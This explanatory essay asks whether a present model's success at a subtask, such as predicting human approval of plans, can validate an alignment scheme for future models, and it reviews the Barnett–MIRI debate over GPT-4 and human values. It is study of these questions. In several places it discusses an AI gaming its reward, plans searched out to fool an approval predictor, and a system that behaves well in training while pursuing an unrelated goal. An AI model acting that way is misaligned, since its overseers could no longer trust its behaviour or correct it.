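# Can Showing That a Current Model Performs a Subtask Validate an Alignment Scheme for Future Models?

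## The inference and what it assumes

An alignment scheme is a proposed method for making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Most schemes have several parts, and each part needs some system to do a particular job, or subtask, such as predicting which of two answers people would prefer or finding the mistake in a long piece of code.

The systems that worry alignment researchers most do not exist yet, so supporters of a scheme cannot show it working on them. They can give an existing model the subtask and report that it does well. A demonstration is a test in which a present model performs the subtask to a stated standard. The target model is the future, more capable system that the scheme's designers want to align. Inferring from a demonstration that the scheme will work on the target model requires at least six premises, which are easy to overlook, and the present model's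 score establishes none of them.

### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple connected units, with a number called a weight for the strength of each connection. Nobody writes its rules by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that the network learns from examples, and that when it makes mistakes, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. In the first stage of training, the network practices predicting the next word or word fragment in enormous quantities of text.

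This produces a base model, which is very good at continuing text but not much use as an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models responded to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through the later stages of training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

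Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one of those later stages. Lambert describes it in three steps. Developers first train the model to follow users' questions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, a second model that scores outputs as people would. Finally, they have the language model produce many answers, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

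The data for the reward model are simpler than one might expect. An annotator sees a query x and two candidate answers, y₁ and y₂, and picks one. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual way of turning such choices into a score, the Bradley–Terry model, which in its standard form supposes that

P(the annotator prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

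Here r is the score. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. If one answer scores 1 point higher, its chance is 73%, and if it scores 2 points higher, its chance is 88%. Training finds the r that makes the annotators' actual choices most probable. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so r ranks the answers to a query but doesn't show whether any of them is good.

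The reward model is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the property its makers care about. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective" and warns of over-optimisation, in which the language model scores higher without getting better at what people wanted. Judging is also separate from acting. Even if the reward model scores answers superbly, the language model's behaviour changes only through a further training step, which can go well or badly.

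### Why nobody can test the scheme on its target

A neural network's abilities come out of training, and its developer discovers them afterwards. The developer has no equivalent of the drawings from which an engineer can often tell whether a bridge will stand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood, and it lists both among the technical reasons why the risks are hard to manage.

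Waiting until the target model exists would help only partly. Many schemes prescribe how to train the model, so developers have to choose a scheme before there is anything to test. Tests of a finished model also have limits. The same report describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results before deployment do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world, and notes that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use. And where the feared failure is a very capable system acting against its developers, a full trial exposes people to the harm that the scheme should prevent. So the evidence has to come from other systems, at least at first. Companies face the same difficulty whenever a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) relies partly on evidence from an earlier model.

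### An example: the approval predictor

Suppose a company wants an AI system to manage a city's power grid. The system generates plans. A model called the approval predictor reads each plan and estimates the probability that informed people, given time to study it, would approve. The system carries out a plan only if the estimate is high enough.

The idea dates back to the 2010s, when the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed "approval-directed agents", which do what their overseer would approve of. A 2026 post, *Act-based approval-directed agents, for IDA skeptics*, explains the appeal, drawing on an earlier discussion by Abram Demski. If developers set up an agent to maximise the rating that a person eventually gives, the agent can get a high rating by manipulating or deceiving that person. If the person instead rates the plan before the agent carries it out, a plan to deceive them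 scores badly.

No person could do the rating, however. The post points out that a person considers several plans a second on an ordinary day, or millions a year, and that a useful amount of AI labour would probably need billions or trillions of evaluations. The scheme therefore needs the approval predictor as a learned substitute for the person. The post is friendly to the idea but sceptical of the training methods Christiano had in mind, and it sees two problems with the substitute. First, its ratings may differ from those the person would give. Second, it shares the person's gaps in knowledge. If the AI system is inventing a futuristic nanotechnology, it will consider plans in terms that no present supervisor understands, and an imitation of the supervisor will understand them no better.

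Suppose researchers collect 1,000 plans and ask a panel of informed people for a verdict on each. A current model predicts the verdicts without seeing them and matches the panel on 950 plans. (These figures and those in the calculations below are invented.) Does this demonstration justify expecting the scheme to work on the target model?

### Six premises

To get from the 95% to a yes, one has to accept all of the following.

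1. The test measures the subtask: the model got its score by predicting approval, and not by some shortcut that happens to work on these 1,000 plans.
2. The scheme needs the subtask, and the subtask is enough when joined with the scheme's other parts.
3. The target model's version of the task is the same task.
4. The ability carries over from the present model to the target model.
5. The ability governs behaviour.
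6. The parts still work when somebody puts them together.

Even measurement is not always easy. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is successfully showing it. A poorly written prompt may hide an ability the model has, and an unbalanced test may credit it with one it lacks. If the panel approved 900 of the 1,000 plans, for example, a program that printed "approve" every time would score 90%, which would make the model's 95% much less impressive. We would need to know how the model did on the 100 plans the panel rejected, because all 50 of its errors might be among them.

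The second premise concerns the design of the scheme, and no test of a model can settle it. Informed people sometimes approve of plans that turn out terribly. If that happens often, the scheme will accept those plans even if the model predicts approval perfectly. The scheme also relies on parts that the demonstration did not test, such as on a plan generator to produce at least one good option and on a description of each plan that omits nothing important.

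The third premise is that the task stays the same, and the fourth is that the ability to do it carries over to the target model. The phrase "predict whether informed people would approve" covers both a ten-line plan for replacing transformers and a plan of 10,000 steps that rests on physics nobody has published, and judging these may be very different tasks. Even if the task stays the same, the ability may not carry over, because the target model will differ from the present one in size, training data and probably training method. A designer can avoid this problem by keeping the present model as the predictor and using the target model only to generate plans. The fourth premise then assumes very little, but the argument depends entirely on the third, because an older and weaker model must now judge the plans of a stronger one.

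The fifth premise requires distinguishing a capability, which is what a system can do, from a disposition, which is what it tends to do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws the distinction in nearly the same words, but calls a disposition a "propensity". Having one does not imply having the other. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but has a bias about gender or age. It can find the best allocation when those factors play no part, but its bias leads it to a worse one when they do.

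They also give the distinction a mathematical form. The usual model of a capability, from the theory of educational testing, makes the chance of success σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the ability of whoever takes the test, b the difficulty of the item and a the steepness of the curve. More ability never hurts. Dispositions differ, since a system can be too cautious for a task as well as too reckless. So they multiply two such curves:

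P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ)),

where θ is now the strength of the disposition and A scales the curve so that it peaks at 1. The chance is high only when θ lies in the band between b_l and b_u. Their illustration is a system with a liking for red that has to pick the pot containing more money. Offered $100 in a red pot and $200 in a blue one, it may well choose correctly in spite of a fairly strong bias. Offered $100 in red and $101 in blue, it goes wrong with even a slight one. The same holds for demonstrations more generally, I would have thought an awkward fact for them: a test made of easy cases will pass systems whose tendencies are somewhat off, and the errors will appear later, in the close cases.

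In their experiment, they prompted each of a set of language models from six families to show more or less of four dispositions, including risk aversion and a willingness to answer without knowing. The strength of a disposition, estimated on one benchmark, predicted behaviour on tasks not used for the estimate, and capability and disposition together predicted it better than either alone. Romero and colleagues, whose team overlaps with theirs, report that this improvement appeared for the willingness to answer without knowing, on benchmarks such as TimeQA and MentalQA, where the supplied passage lacks the answer to half the questions. The evidence is limited, because the researchers induced the dispositions themselves and a question-answering benchmark is very different from a power grid, but it establishes that a measure of capability leaves out something that affects what a model does.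 In the example, the system may be able to predict that a plan would horrify people and still carry it out, if nothing in its workings makes its choice of plan depend on that prediction.

The parts also have to work together. The 95% came from plans that nobody had selected for their score. Inside the scheme, a generator searches for plans that score well, and this search also finds plans that the predictor wrongly scores highly. If the predictor wrongly approves 1% of harmful plans, a single harmful plan has a 1% chance of passing, but if the generator tries 1,000 harmful variants, about ten would pass. Researchers call the intensity of such a search optimisation pressure, and testing the predictor alone applies none.

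### What a success can support

People who cite a demonstration may have quite different conclusions in mind, and the premises they need differ accordingly.

The most modest conclusion is that a particular obstacle is not fatal. A critic might argue that the scheme is hopeless because human approval is too subtle for any model to learn from text. If the test was sound, 950 correct predictions out of 1,000, including a decent share of the rejected plans, are strong evidence against that claim. This conclusion requires little beyond the measurement premise, but it does not answer any other objection to the scheme.

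A supporter who says "this part works" is making a stronger claim, that the approval predictor will work inside the scheme on the plans the target model produces. For that to be true, the task must stay the same, the ability must carry over, and the predictor must stay accurate under search. The claim that "the scheme works" requires all six premises.

Arguments go wrong when they confuse the claim that a demonstration removes an obstacle to a scheme with the claim that it proves the scheme works. A supporter may correctly present the demonstration as an answer to a critic, but a reader may conclude that the scheme itself has been tested successfully. Sceptics make the opposite mistake just as commonly when they object that the demonstration does not prove the scheme, though its supporter claimed only to have removed an obstacle. Much of the dispute over GPT-4 and human values is about which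 of these claims is being made.

### How far a success should move a belief

Probability theory gives a way to say how much a demonstration is worth. Bayes' rule, in its likelihood-ratio form, is

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio.

The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the claim is true divided by the probability of the result if the claim is false.

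Suppose the claim "the scheme will work on the target model" has a prior probability of 0.20, or odds of 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. Suppose also that a current model would pass the demonstration with probability 0.95 if the scheme will work and 0.85 if it will not. The second probability is high because a scheme can fail for many reasons unrelated to whether current models can predict a panel's verdicts.

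If the model passes, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.85, or about 1.12. The odds rise from 0.25 to about 0.28, or a probability of about 0.22. If the model fails, the ratio is 0.05 / 0.15, or one third. The odds fall to about 0.083 and the probability to about 0.08.

So a success raises the probability that the scheme works by two percentage points, and a failure lowers it by twelve. A success adds little because it was already expected (its overall probability was 0.87), and an expected result cannot change a reasonable belief much. The average of the two updated probabilities, weighted by how likely each outcome is, is still 0.20, as it must be. It would take thirteen independent successes of this strength to raise the probability above one half, and thirteen runs of much the same benchmark are nothing like independent.

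The asymmetry comes from the subtask being necessary. If the scheme cannot work without an approval predictor, then the model will almost always pass if the scheme works, so a failure is strong evidence against the scheme. If the subtask were strictly necessary and the test were perfect, the 0.95 would be 1 and a failure would prove that the scheme will not work. But this holds only if present models should already be able to do the subtask. Suppose it is hard enough that a present model would pass with probability 0.5 if the scheme will work, and 0.4 if it will not. A failure then lowers the probability that the scheme will work only from 0.20 to about 0.17, because the most likely explanation is that the model was too weak and a later one will succeed.

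If a scheme that will not work would probably fail the test, a pass is strong evidence that the scheme will work. The strength of the evidence depends mainly on the chance that such a scheme passes anyway. The table holds the prior at 0.20 and the chance that a working scheme passes at 0.95.

| Chance of a pass if the scheme will not work | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
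|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.01 |

Researchers have some control over the probability that a predictor passes the test if it would fail in the scheme. They can fill the test with plans written to win approval while doing harm, or draw the plans from fields where the panel members needed a week of study before they agreed. They can also let a strong generator search for plans that fool the predictor for a month and count the bad plans that get through. A predictor that would fail in the scheme has a fair chance of failing these tests first. Much of the disagreement about what a given demonstration is worth comes from different estimates of this probability, so it helps if people state theirs. If two people accept the same result and the same prior, but one estimates the probability at 0.85 and the other at 0.40, they will put the chance that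 the predictor works in the scheme at 0.22 and 0.37 respectively.

Similarly, if each of the six premises has a probability of 0.9, which is generous, and they are independent, the probability that all six hold is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. A demonstration that made one premise certain would raise this to 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

Assuming independence may make the estimate too low or too high. If one underlying fact determines whether all the premises hold, the joint probability may be as high as 0.9. This could happen if, for instance, training produces much the same concepts and habits in every large model, because the task, the ability and its effect on behaviour would then all tend to carry over together. At the other extreme, if no two premises ever fail together, the six 10% chances of failure add up and the joint probability is only 0.4. Some of the premises do conflict in this way. The more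 the choice of plans depends on the predictor's score, the more a generator gains by finding the predictor's errors, so making the ability govern behaviour can make it harder for the parts to work in combination. The list of premises is also somewhat arbitrary. Splitting a premise in two lowers the product unless the probabilities of the pieces rise to match, and a scheme with a backup may survive the failure of a premise that looked essential. The 0.53 is a useful warning that six likely premises are not very likely to all hold, but it should not be used as an estimate for any actual scheme.

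### The extrapolator's circle

Other sciences have faced this problem for much longer. Toxicologists feed a substance to rats to learn how it affects people. Economists test a policy in one region because a government wants to apply it in another. The philosopher Daniel Steel discussed such cases in *Across the Boundaries* (2008) and named their central difficulty the extrapolator's circle.

Trott sets out the argument in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. Extrapolation is worthwhile only when we cannot learn enough by studying the target directly. But to trust an extrapolation, we need to know that the studied system and the target are alike in the respects that affect the result. Finding that out seems to require detailed knowledge of how the target works, and anyone with that knowledge would not need the other system. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, also traces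 the worry to a 1996 work by Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks.

One response is to assume that results carry over unless there is a particular reason to think otherwise. Steel calls this simple induction. Trott notes that, oddly, knowing less about the two systems makes the extrapolation appear better justified, because people can name fewer differences between them. An argument that the target model will be "just a bigger language model" has this weakness if it rests only on nobody having yet described the difference.

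Khosrowi separates three levels at which two populations may differ, and all three apply well to the approval predictor. The mix of cases may differ, for example if the target model proposes more long plans and fewer short ones. The strength of an influence may differ, so that each extra page of a plan reduces the predictor's accuracy more than it used to. Or the structure may differ, as when a score that used to decide which plan went ahead no longer affects the choice. Economists have good methods for the first, which involve measuring the mix in the target and reweighting the results. Khosrowi objects that reweighting helps only if the populations already match at the other two levels, and checking that leads back into the circle.

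Steel's own answer is comparative process tracing. One works out the chain of causes in the system one can study, identifies the points where the target is most likely to differ in a way that matters, and compares the two systems only at those points. His main case is aflatoxin, a poison from mould. It caused cancer in rats and apparently not in mice. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many of them also carried hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too. Researchers could not ethically feed people aflatoxin to learn whether they responded more like rats or mice, so they compared how the three species process it. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three. In the second phase, mice detoxified the poison very effectively, but rats and humans did not. In rats, a product of the poison bound to DNA in liver cells and caused a characteristic mutation, and the same mutation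 appeared in human cells in a dish. The researchers concluded that rats were the better guide to humans, though they had not observed the whole process in a living person.

The method saves the most effort when the chain has a bottleneck, a late stage through which every effect on the outcome must pass. Khosrowi explains that if a change at the start of the chain still shows up at the bottleneck in the target, then either the earlier stages are alike or their differences do not block the effect, and for this purpose it does not matter which.

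The method supports only a fairly weak conclusion. Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, restates Steel's theorem that if a factor promotes an outcome in the studied population, and the routes by which it acts there do not have opposing effects, then it also promotes the outcome in the target as long as the mechanism runs undisrupted in at least some members. The theorem gives the direction of an effect but not its size. With a power grid at stake, a developer would want to know much more than that the predictor will have some good influence on some choices. Russo broadly agrees with Steel but also thinks that a step is missing, because several different mechanisms can produce the same pattern of probabilities, so finding the same pattern in two systems does not prove that they share a mechanism.

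Khosrowi's objection is more serious for AI. When scientists studied aflatoxin, people had already eaten it and some had fallen ill, so the task was to attribute an effect that had already happened. Khosrowi calls this attributive extrapolation. Predictive extrapolation concerns an intervention that nobody has yet tried in the target. For example, suppose that free bed nets cut malaria in one region and a government wants to know whether they will do so in another. The nets work only if people hang them up, and in some places people have used them for fishing. If the second region has never had nets, its records cannot show how people there would use them, because there is no variation in net use to compare. The government could find out by handing out nets there, but then it would no longer need to extrapolate.

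A scheme for a future model is an extreme predictive case, because no part of the target model can be tested or questioned before it is trained. The second region, by contrast, already exists, and Khosrowi suggests testing parts of the chain separately there. Researchers could expose local mosquitoes to the nets or ask residents what they would do with a net, while acknowledging that people may misjudge their own behaviour or have reasons to misreport it.

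Philosophers and statisticians have not agreed on a replacement. *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* (2022) rates Steel's account the best so far but suggests that some extrapolations may succeed without any process tracing. In drug development, regulators must decide whether results from one group of patients hold for another. *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another* (2026) reviews the formal methods for doing this and finds no consensus on how to assess the similarity of the two populations. It also warns that when data from the target population are scarce, the choice of extrapolation model may substantially influence the conclusion. Some of the methods it reviews cap the weight given to outside data. Since there are no data from a target model that does not exist, such a cap would leave most of the question unanswered.

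Unlike the toxicologist, AI developers can test intermediate cases, because there will be a series of models between today's and the target. They can test each one as soon as it exists, before they trust it with much. In the example, the natural bottleneck is the point where the system uses the predictor's estimate to choose a plan. Researchers could artificially lower the estimate for a plan, see whether the system rejects that plan, and repeat this with every new model. If the link between estimate and choice held through five generations, that would be much better evidence about the sixth than any score on 1,000 plans, provided that the sixth differed from the fifth no more than the fifth had from the fourth. Nobody can determine from the first five whether that condition will hold.

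## What a model's ability to judge human values shows

Matthew Barnett (2023) made a well-known argument of this kind about human values in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He observed that OpenAI's GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person, and concluded that one part of alignment was easier than some prominent pessimists had claimed. He had in mind Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that was studying the theory of AI alignment long before language models worked well. All three replied, and none of them was persuaded.

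The two sides agree on nearly everything about GPT-4, but disagree about what the earlier writers had said was hard and how much a good judge of outcomes helps.

### What earlier writers said was hard

The dispute goes back to Yudkowsky's story *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, in which your mother is inside a burning building and you have a time machine that grants wishes. You give the machine a formula, and the better a future scores on it, the less likely the machine is to reset time and try again. You choose your mother's distance from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes, killing her and throwing her body high into the air, which scores very well. You could add that she must be alive, but then she might come out badly burned. The formula has to include everything you care about, and people care about many things. Writers at MIRI call this the complexity of value.

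Soares stated the worry more formally in MIRI's technical writing. In *The Value Learning Problem*, he warned that a superintelligent machine would do what its programmers had written it to do, which might fit their intentions poorly. In 2016 he added that safely extracting preferences from a model of a person "would be no easy task". In a talk the following year, he described the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, and said it was pretty realistic for a fictional depiction of AI.

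The task that these texts describe is value identification, which means obtaining a usable function or judge that tells good outcomes from bad ones.

### Barnett's argument

Barnett reads the texts as saying that value identification would be hard, or at least not trivial. He then points out that GPT-4 generally gives reasonable answers to ethical questions and does what people meant even when they typed something slightly different. He argues that once a later version can handle pictures and other inputs as well as text, developers will be able to ask it whether an outcome is good and use the answer as their value function. So this part of the problem looks easier than MIRI's writers made it sound.

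It is important to distinguish three properties an AI system may have. It may understand human values, in the sense that it could predict what people would object to, and still be useless as a judge because it lies or stays silent. It may be a judge that developers can consult openly whenever they like. Or it may care about human values, in the sense that it acts to promote them. Barnett's claim is about the second property. He opens the post by denying that MIRI thought AI systems would fail to understand human values, and he asks readers who remember only one thing to remember that. He also says he isn't arguing that GPT-4 cares about maximising human value.

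In the city power grid example, then, Barnett is saying that somebody has more or less built the approval predictor, not that the rest of the scheme exists.

He offers only informal evidence, with no experiment or score, and relies on readers having tried GPT-4 themselves. Others had formed the same impression. A few months earlier, Goertzel (2023) wrote in *AI Now Predicts Human Ethical Judgments Quite Well* that GPT-4 could judge how good an action was by commonsense standards, given a description of it and its context, and could do a decent job of imagining how people with other moral outlooks would judge it. Because Goertzel thought such models were still far from general intelligence, he concluded that ethical reasoning was not one of the harder problems in reaching it.

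Barnett's conclusion is also fairly limited. He doesn't think value identification has been completely solved. He thinks the complexity of value shows that AI systems must learn values from data, because nobody could write them all down. Since everyone now builds AI systems that learn from data anyway, he thinks this is little evidence about whether alignment is hard.

### The replies from MIRI

Yudkowsky answered that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict whether a person will give something a thumbs-up. He thinks getting an AI system to predict people well is theoretically straightforward, but giving it a particular set of preferences is not. He said that MIRI's arguments had always concerned preferences. The complexity of value matters because an unreliable method of installing preferences becomes more dangerous when those preferences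 are complicated. He compared progress in prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual-motion machine. The machine would need bearings, but it would be a mistake to become much more hopeful about it after seeing good ones.

Barnett complained, with some justification, that this rebutted a claim he had explicitly rejected. Another participant then restated the disagreement in terms Barnett accepted as reasonably accurate. In this version, MIRI argues that human values are a small target, so an AI system will not come to care about them by luck. Barnett argues that the target is now easy to describe, because a few lines of code can "call GPT and ask it what's good". The AI system would need to care only about the output of that code, and a pointer to the code is short even if a full description of human values is long.

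Someone in the same discussion replied that "phone a random person and ask what's good" is also a short instruction, yet nobody thinks that telephones solved part of the alignment problem. Bensinger made the general demand behind this objection, that optimists describe a concrete way to use good language understanding to make alignment easier.

The telephone comparison has a decent answer. A person on the phone is slow, knows little of the context and could not follow a superintelligent system's reasoning even if it sent them all of it. A language model built into the system could read the plan as the system writes it and judge every step. So GPT-4, unlike a telephone, supplies a human-like judge that is practical to consult constantly. But the objection still partly holds, because a copy of an ordinary person's judgement is no better than the original, and an ordinary person would misjudge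 many of the plans that worry MIRI.

People often cite Bensinger's essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care", written years earlier, to show that MIRI never worried about specifying values, but Barnett reads it differently. On his reading, the genie pursues exactly the objective its programmers gave it and doesn't care what they intended. Bensinger's essay explains that the programmers write the objective while they still understand human values imperfectly, and the system keeps that objective long after it has become clever enough to see what was wrong with it.

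On this reading, the order of events matters. In the essay, the system comes to understand human values only after its objective is fixed, when it is too late for the programmers to use that understanding. Language models reverse the order, because developers have a system that can discuss human values in detail before they choose what to train it towards. This seems to be Barnett's strongest point. It removes one reason for expecting the wrong objective, though it does not show that training will give the system the objective they choose.

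Soares suggested that Barnett might mean that values had turned out to be easy to extract from human data, so that "value" is a concept more like "diamond" than like random noise. Barnett said this was the closest interpretation so far. But Soares estimated that choosing something worth optimising for is less than 20% of the alignment problem, and that most of the rest is how to point a powerful system at anything at all. Even within that 20%, he said, the hard part is singling out concepts that remain good when a powerful system optimises for them, rather than knowing that you should call an ambulance for a woman in labour when your car has a flat tyre. Barnett replied that this example understated GPT-4's abilities, because in a long conversation it shows a grasp of much finer moral distinctions.

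Bensinger also disputed the use of the cauldron example. He said that he and his colleagues had used it to illustrate a gap in the theory of rational agents, because nobody could formally describe an optimiser that fills a bucket, stops, and causes no large side effects. He said they had never meant to predict that engineers could not build a machine that fills buckets, so a language model that handles such requests sensibly does not close that gap. Another commenter remembered a broader message, that nobody knew how to direct a general-purpose AI system to do a simple everyday task safely.

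Defenders of MIRI's position say that caring is much harder to produce than knowing because reality "bites back" at false beliefs. A system that reasons badly about economics will probably do badly at other subjects too, so any broad test of competence penalises the defect. Wrong preferences carry no such penalty, since a system can be excellent at astrophysics without valuing human welfare. A commenter writing as 1a3orn objected that developers decide what training penalises, and they can penalise bad conduct as heavily as bad physics. The reply was that a system with an unrelated goal, which expects to achieve it by behaving well for now, would get the same marks in training as one with the intended goal. Tests of moral judgement cannot show whether training produces the first kind of system, because that is a question about behaviour.

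### Did anyone's theory rule the result out?

A result counts against a theory only if the theory made the result less likely. Soares says he was not surprised that GPT-4 answered ethical questions well. He recalls that in late 2021 or early 2022, some people from OpenAI, or possibly Anthropic, suggested testing whether language models have trouble with such questions. He predicted that they would be no harder for the models than other questions, and he regarded GPT-4's success as very weak evidence about anything.

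This reasoning is correct as far as it goes. If somebody gave the result a probability of 0.95 whether alignment is easy or hard, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the result should not change their view of how hard alignment is. But the prediction dates from 2021. OpenAI had released GPT-3, the predecessor of GPT-4, in 2020, so Soares had already seen a language model that could write fluent paragraphs about almost anything. As one commenter pointed out, Barnett was asking how views should have changed between about 2007 and 2023. The prediction shows only that Soares had made most of that change by 2021.

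The earlier record is more mixed. In a remark that Barnett quotes, Bensinger concedes that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match people at science in general. Yudkowsky says much the same. In 2010 someone wrote to him that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and he called it well said. People sometimes quote the line as his own. The surrounding discussion was about how quickly one ability would follow the other, so it is weak evidence of which parts of alignment he thought were hard. It does suggest that he did not expect developers to spend years with a fluent and fairly cooperative judge of human values but no superintelligence. Barnett suspects that this expectation made specifying objectives look so difficult, because language understanding would have arrived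 too late to help.

So the strength of the evidence depends on the claim. The table uses invented probabilities to show how much that strength can differ between two claims. Each claim starts with a probability of 0.5, and the observed result is that by 2023 a language model judges everyday outcomes about as well as an ordinary person.

| Claim | Chance of the result if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
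|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers will get a usable judge of everyday values only when superintelligence is imminent | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| It will be hard to make a superintelligent system care about what the judge approves | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.48 |

Someone who held both views in 2007 should have lost most of their confidence in the view about timing and almost none in the view about caring. Barnett and his critics can therefore both be right about how much to update, because they are updating their confidence in different claims. People outside MIRI who had learned about alignment mainly from the stories of genies and brooms probably held a view closer to the one about timing, so GPT-4 should have surprised them.

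The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who broadly sides with MIRI, made a further point that Soares's reply does not address. If GPT-4 had lacked common sense about right and wrong, pessimists would surely have taken this as bad news, so its success must be at least slightly good news.

If the claim about caring is compatible with every possible score on a test of moral judgement, high scores don't count against it, but its defenders should name some other observation that would. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) raise this complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, and say their critics have no standard argument and no single text that one could answer. The obvious place to look for evidence that could count against the claim is in what models do when nobody is asking them for a verdict.

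### How accurate the judge has to be

Barnett counts value identification as adequately solved when the judge is "about as good as humans", meaning that its verdicts fairly accurately reflect those of ordinary people. He expects some readers to say that a superintelligent system needs a much better judge, and he replies that this standard is unreasonable and differs from the one in Yudkowsky's essay. The essay describes the problem as capturing the judgements that *you* would make, which are complicated but finite and already in your head. That problem does not involve an idealised moral theory that no living person has access to.

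He also has some support, unexpectedly, from Yudkowsky's later list of reasons for expecting disaster. There, Yudkowsky says that by alignment he means that the system should not kill literally everyone. He does not mean perfection, exact agreement with human values, or good answers to dilemmas on which sensible people differ. GPT-4, like any ordinary person, would judge correctly that killing everyone is bad.

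MIRI's standard, however, applies to a judge under optimisation pressure, when the best-scoring outcome may be one that no one has ever considered. MIRI's writers use the term "edge instantiation" for the tendency of a powerful search to end up at such extremes. A judge could agree with people about every situation that has come up and still give a high score to something monstrous. Soares's phrase "robustly worth optimizing for" is about this risk, and so is Mowshowitz's concern. GPT-4's training rewarded it for answers that raters liked, so Mowshowitz thinks it has learned which preferences people consciously express when they have little time to think. That mostly works while the system is weak, but he expects the problem of the literal genie to return by a different route under far more optimisation.

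Researchers disagree about how much damage a slightly wrong judge of human values would do. Yudkowsky has suggested that if one took an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value of the resulting future would fall rapidly. His examples include a future that leaves out boredom and so repeats one excellent experience forever. Katja Grace has pointed out that these are rather special ways of being slightly wrong. Deleting a whole component of what people value is a different error from, say, weighting it 5% too heavily, and we cannot infer from examples of the first how much damage the second would do.

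*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* takes an intermediate position, comparing AI systems to image classifiers. Classifiers sometimes fail on altered pictures that would fool no human, so they evidently do not sort images quite as people do. They may still be reliable enough for practical use, including on images unlike those in their training data. An AI system with somewhat alien concepts of harm or honesty might be reliable enough in the same way. However, the essay calls it extremely dangerous to rely on this in a system that is smarter than people and has strange drives.

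"As good as humans" is also vague, because people disagree. Suppose 70% of people approve of a plan and 30% object. A judge that always reports the majority view will contradict the 30%, even if it reports that view accurately. A judge that judges on one user's behalf has to identify which group that user belongs to, and one that advises a government may need to report the split. These are separate subtasks, and a model could do well at one and poorly at another. Goertzel's remark about different moral outlooks concerns the ability to represent the split, while Barnett's definition seems to concern the majority view.

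Barnett leaves room for a higher standard. When a critic said that the specification problem was still unsolved, he listed several things this might mean. He was most sympathetic to the interpretation that GPT-4 comes close to solving value identification as MIRI had defined it, but that solving it turns out not to be enough for the hard parts of specifying a safe objective. If so, Barnett is right about the history, and MIRI's writers are also right about how much difficulty remains.

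### Wentworth's route from prediction to values

Three years before Barnett's post, John Wentworth asked in *Alignment By Default* (2020) whether ordinary training might produce an aligned system without anyone finding a special method. He put the chance at about 10%. He described how a model could acquire a concept of human values and then come to act on it, and he estimated the probability of each step separately.

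He begins with a thought experiment about a simulation that tracks every molecule in a group of people. It could predict anything they do, so in a sense it contains everything there is to know about their values. But nothing in it is labelled "values", so nobody could use it to tell good from bad without first working out which patterns of molecules to look at. Similarly, a molecular simulation of a forest contains the trees but has no variable for "tree".

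Researchers have found that real neural networks trained only to predict, by contrast, often represent "tree" very simply, by the activity of a single unit or a particular combination of a few. Because this happens across many designs and datasets, Wentworth looks for a general explanation. He proposes that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of the information about a thing that matters far away from it. A tree's species and height affect things a hundred metres away, but the exact positions of the molecules in its trunk do not, because random disturbances in between wipe out their influence. A network has limited capacity and cannot track every molecule, so keeping only the summary is a good use of that capacity.

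Wentworth thinks that "human" is an abstraction of the same sort, and that humans have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. Evolution assembled human values haphazardly, but it assembled trees that way too. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction, including neural networks, will develop a simple internal representation of human values.

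Sceptics doubt that what holds for trees also holds for values. One argument is that an AI system's concepts will most resemble ours when they serve only to predict the natural world, so it would not be surprising if a system had a distinct concept of an electron. The resemblance should be weaker for concepts that guide action, and weaker still for concepts that refer to the thinker's own workings. For example, people call a thing "easy to understand" partly because understanding takes effort, and a system for which nothing takes effort may have no such concept. Much of human value plainly involves concepts of this kind.

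Wentworth expects most of the trouble at the next stage, when developers train the predictor further on data about what people want. Any such data are a proxy for human values, since raters approve of some bad outcomes when they don't notice the problem. The system can fit most of the ratings by using its representation of human values, but it can fit slightly more of them by modeling the process that produced them, including the raters' mistakes. A system that models this process has learned to produce what people will say is good.

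Wentworth hopes that the system already has a simple representation of human values, and that the data are too noisy to reveal that modelling the raters would work better. The data must still be good enough to pick out human values, and he warns that there may be no level of data quality that meets both conditions.

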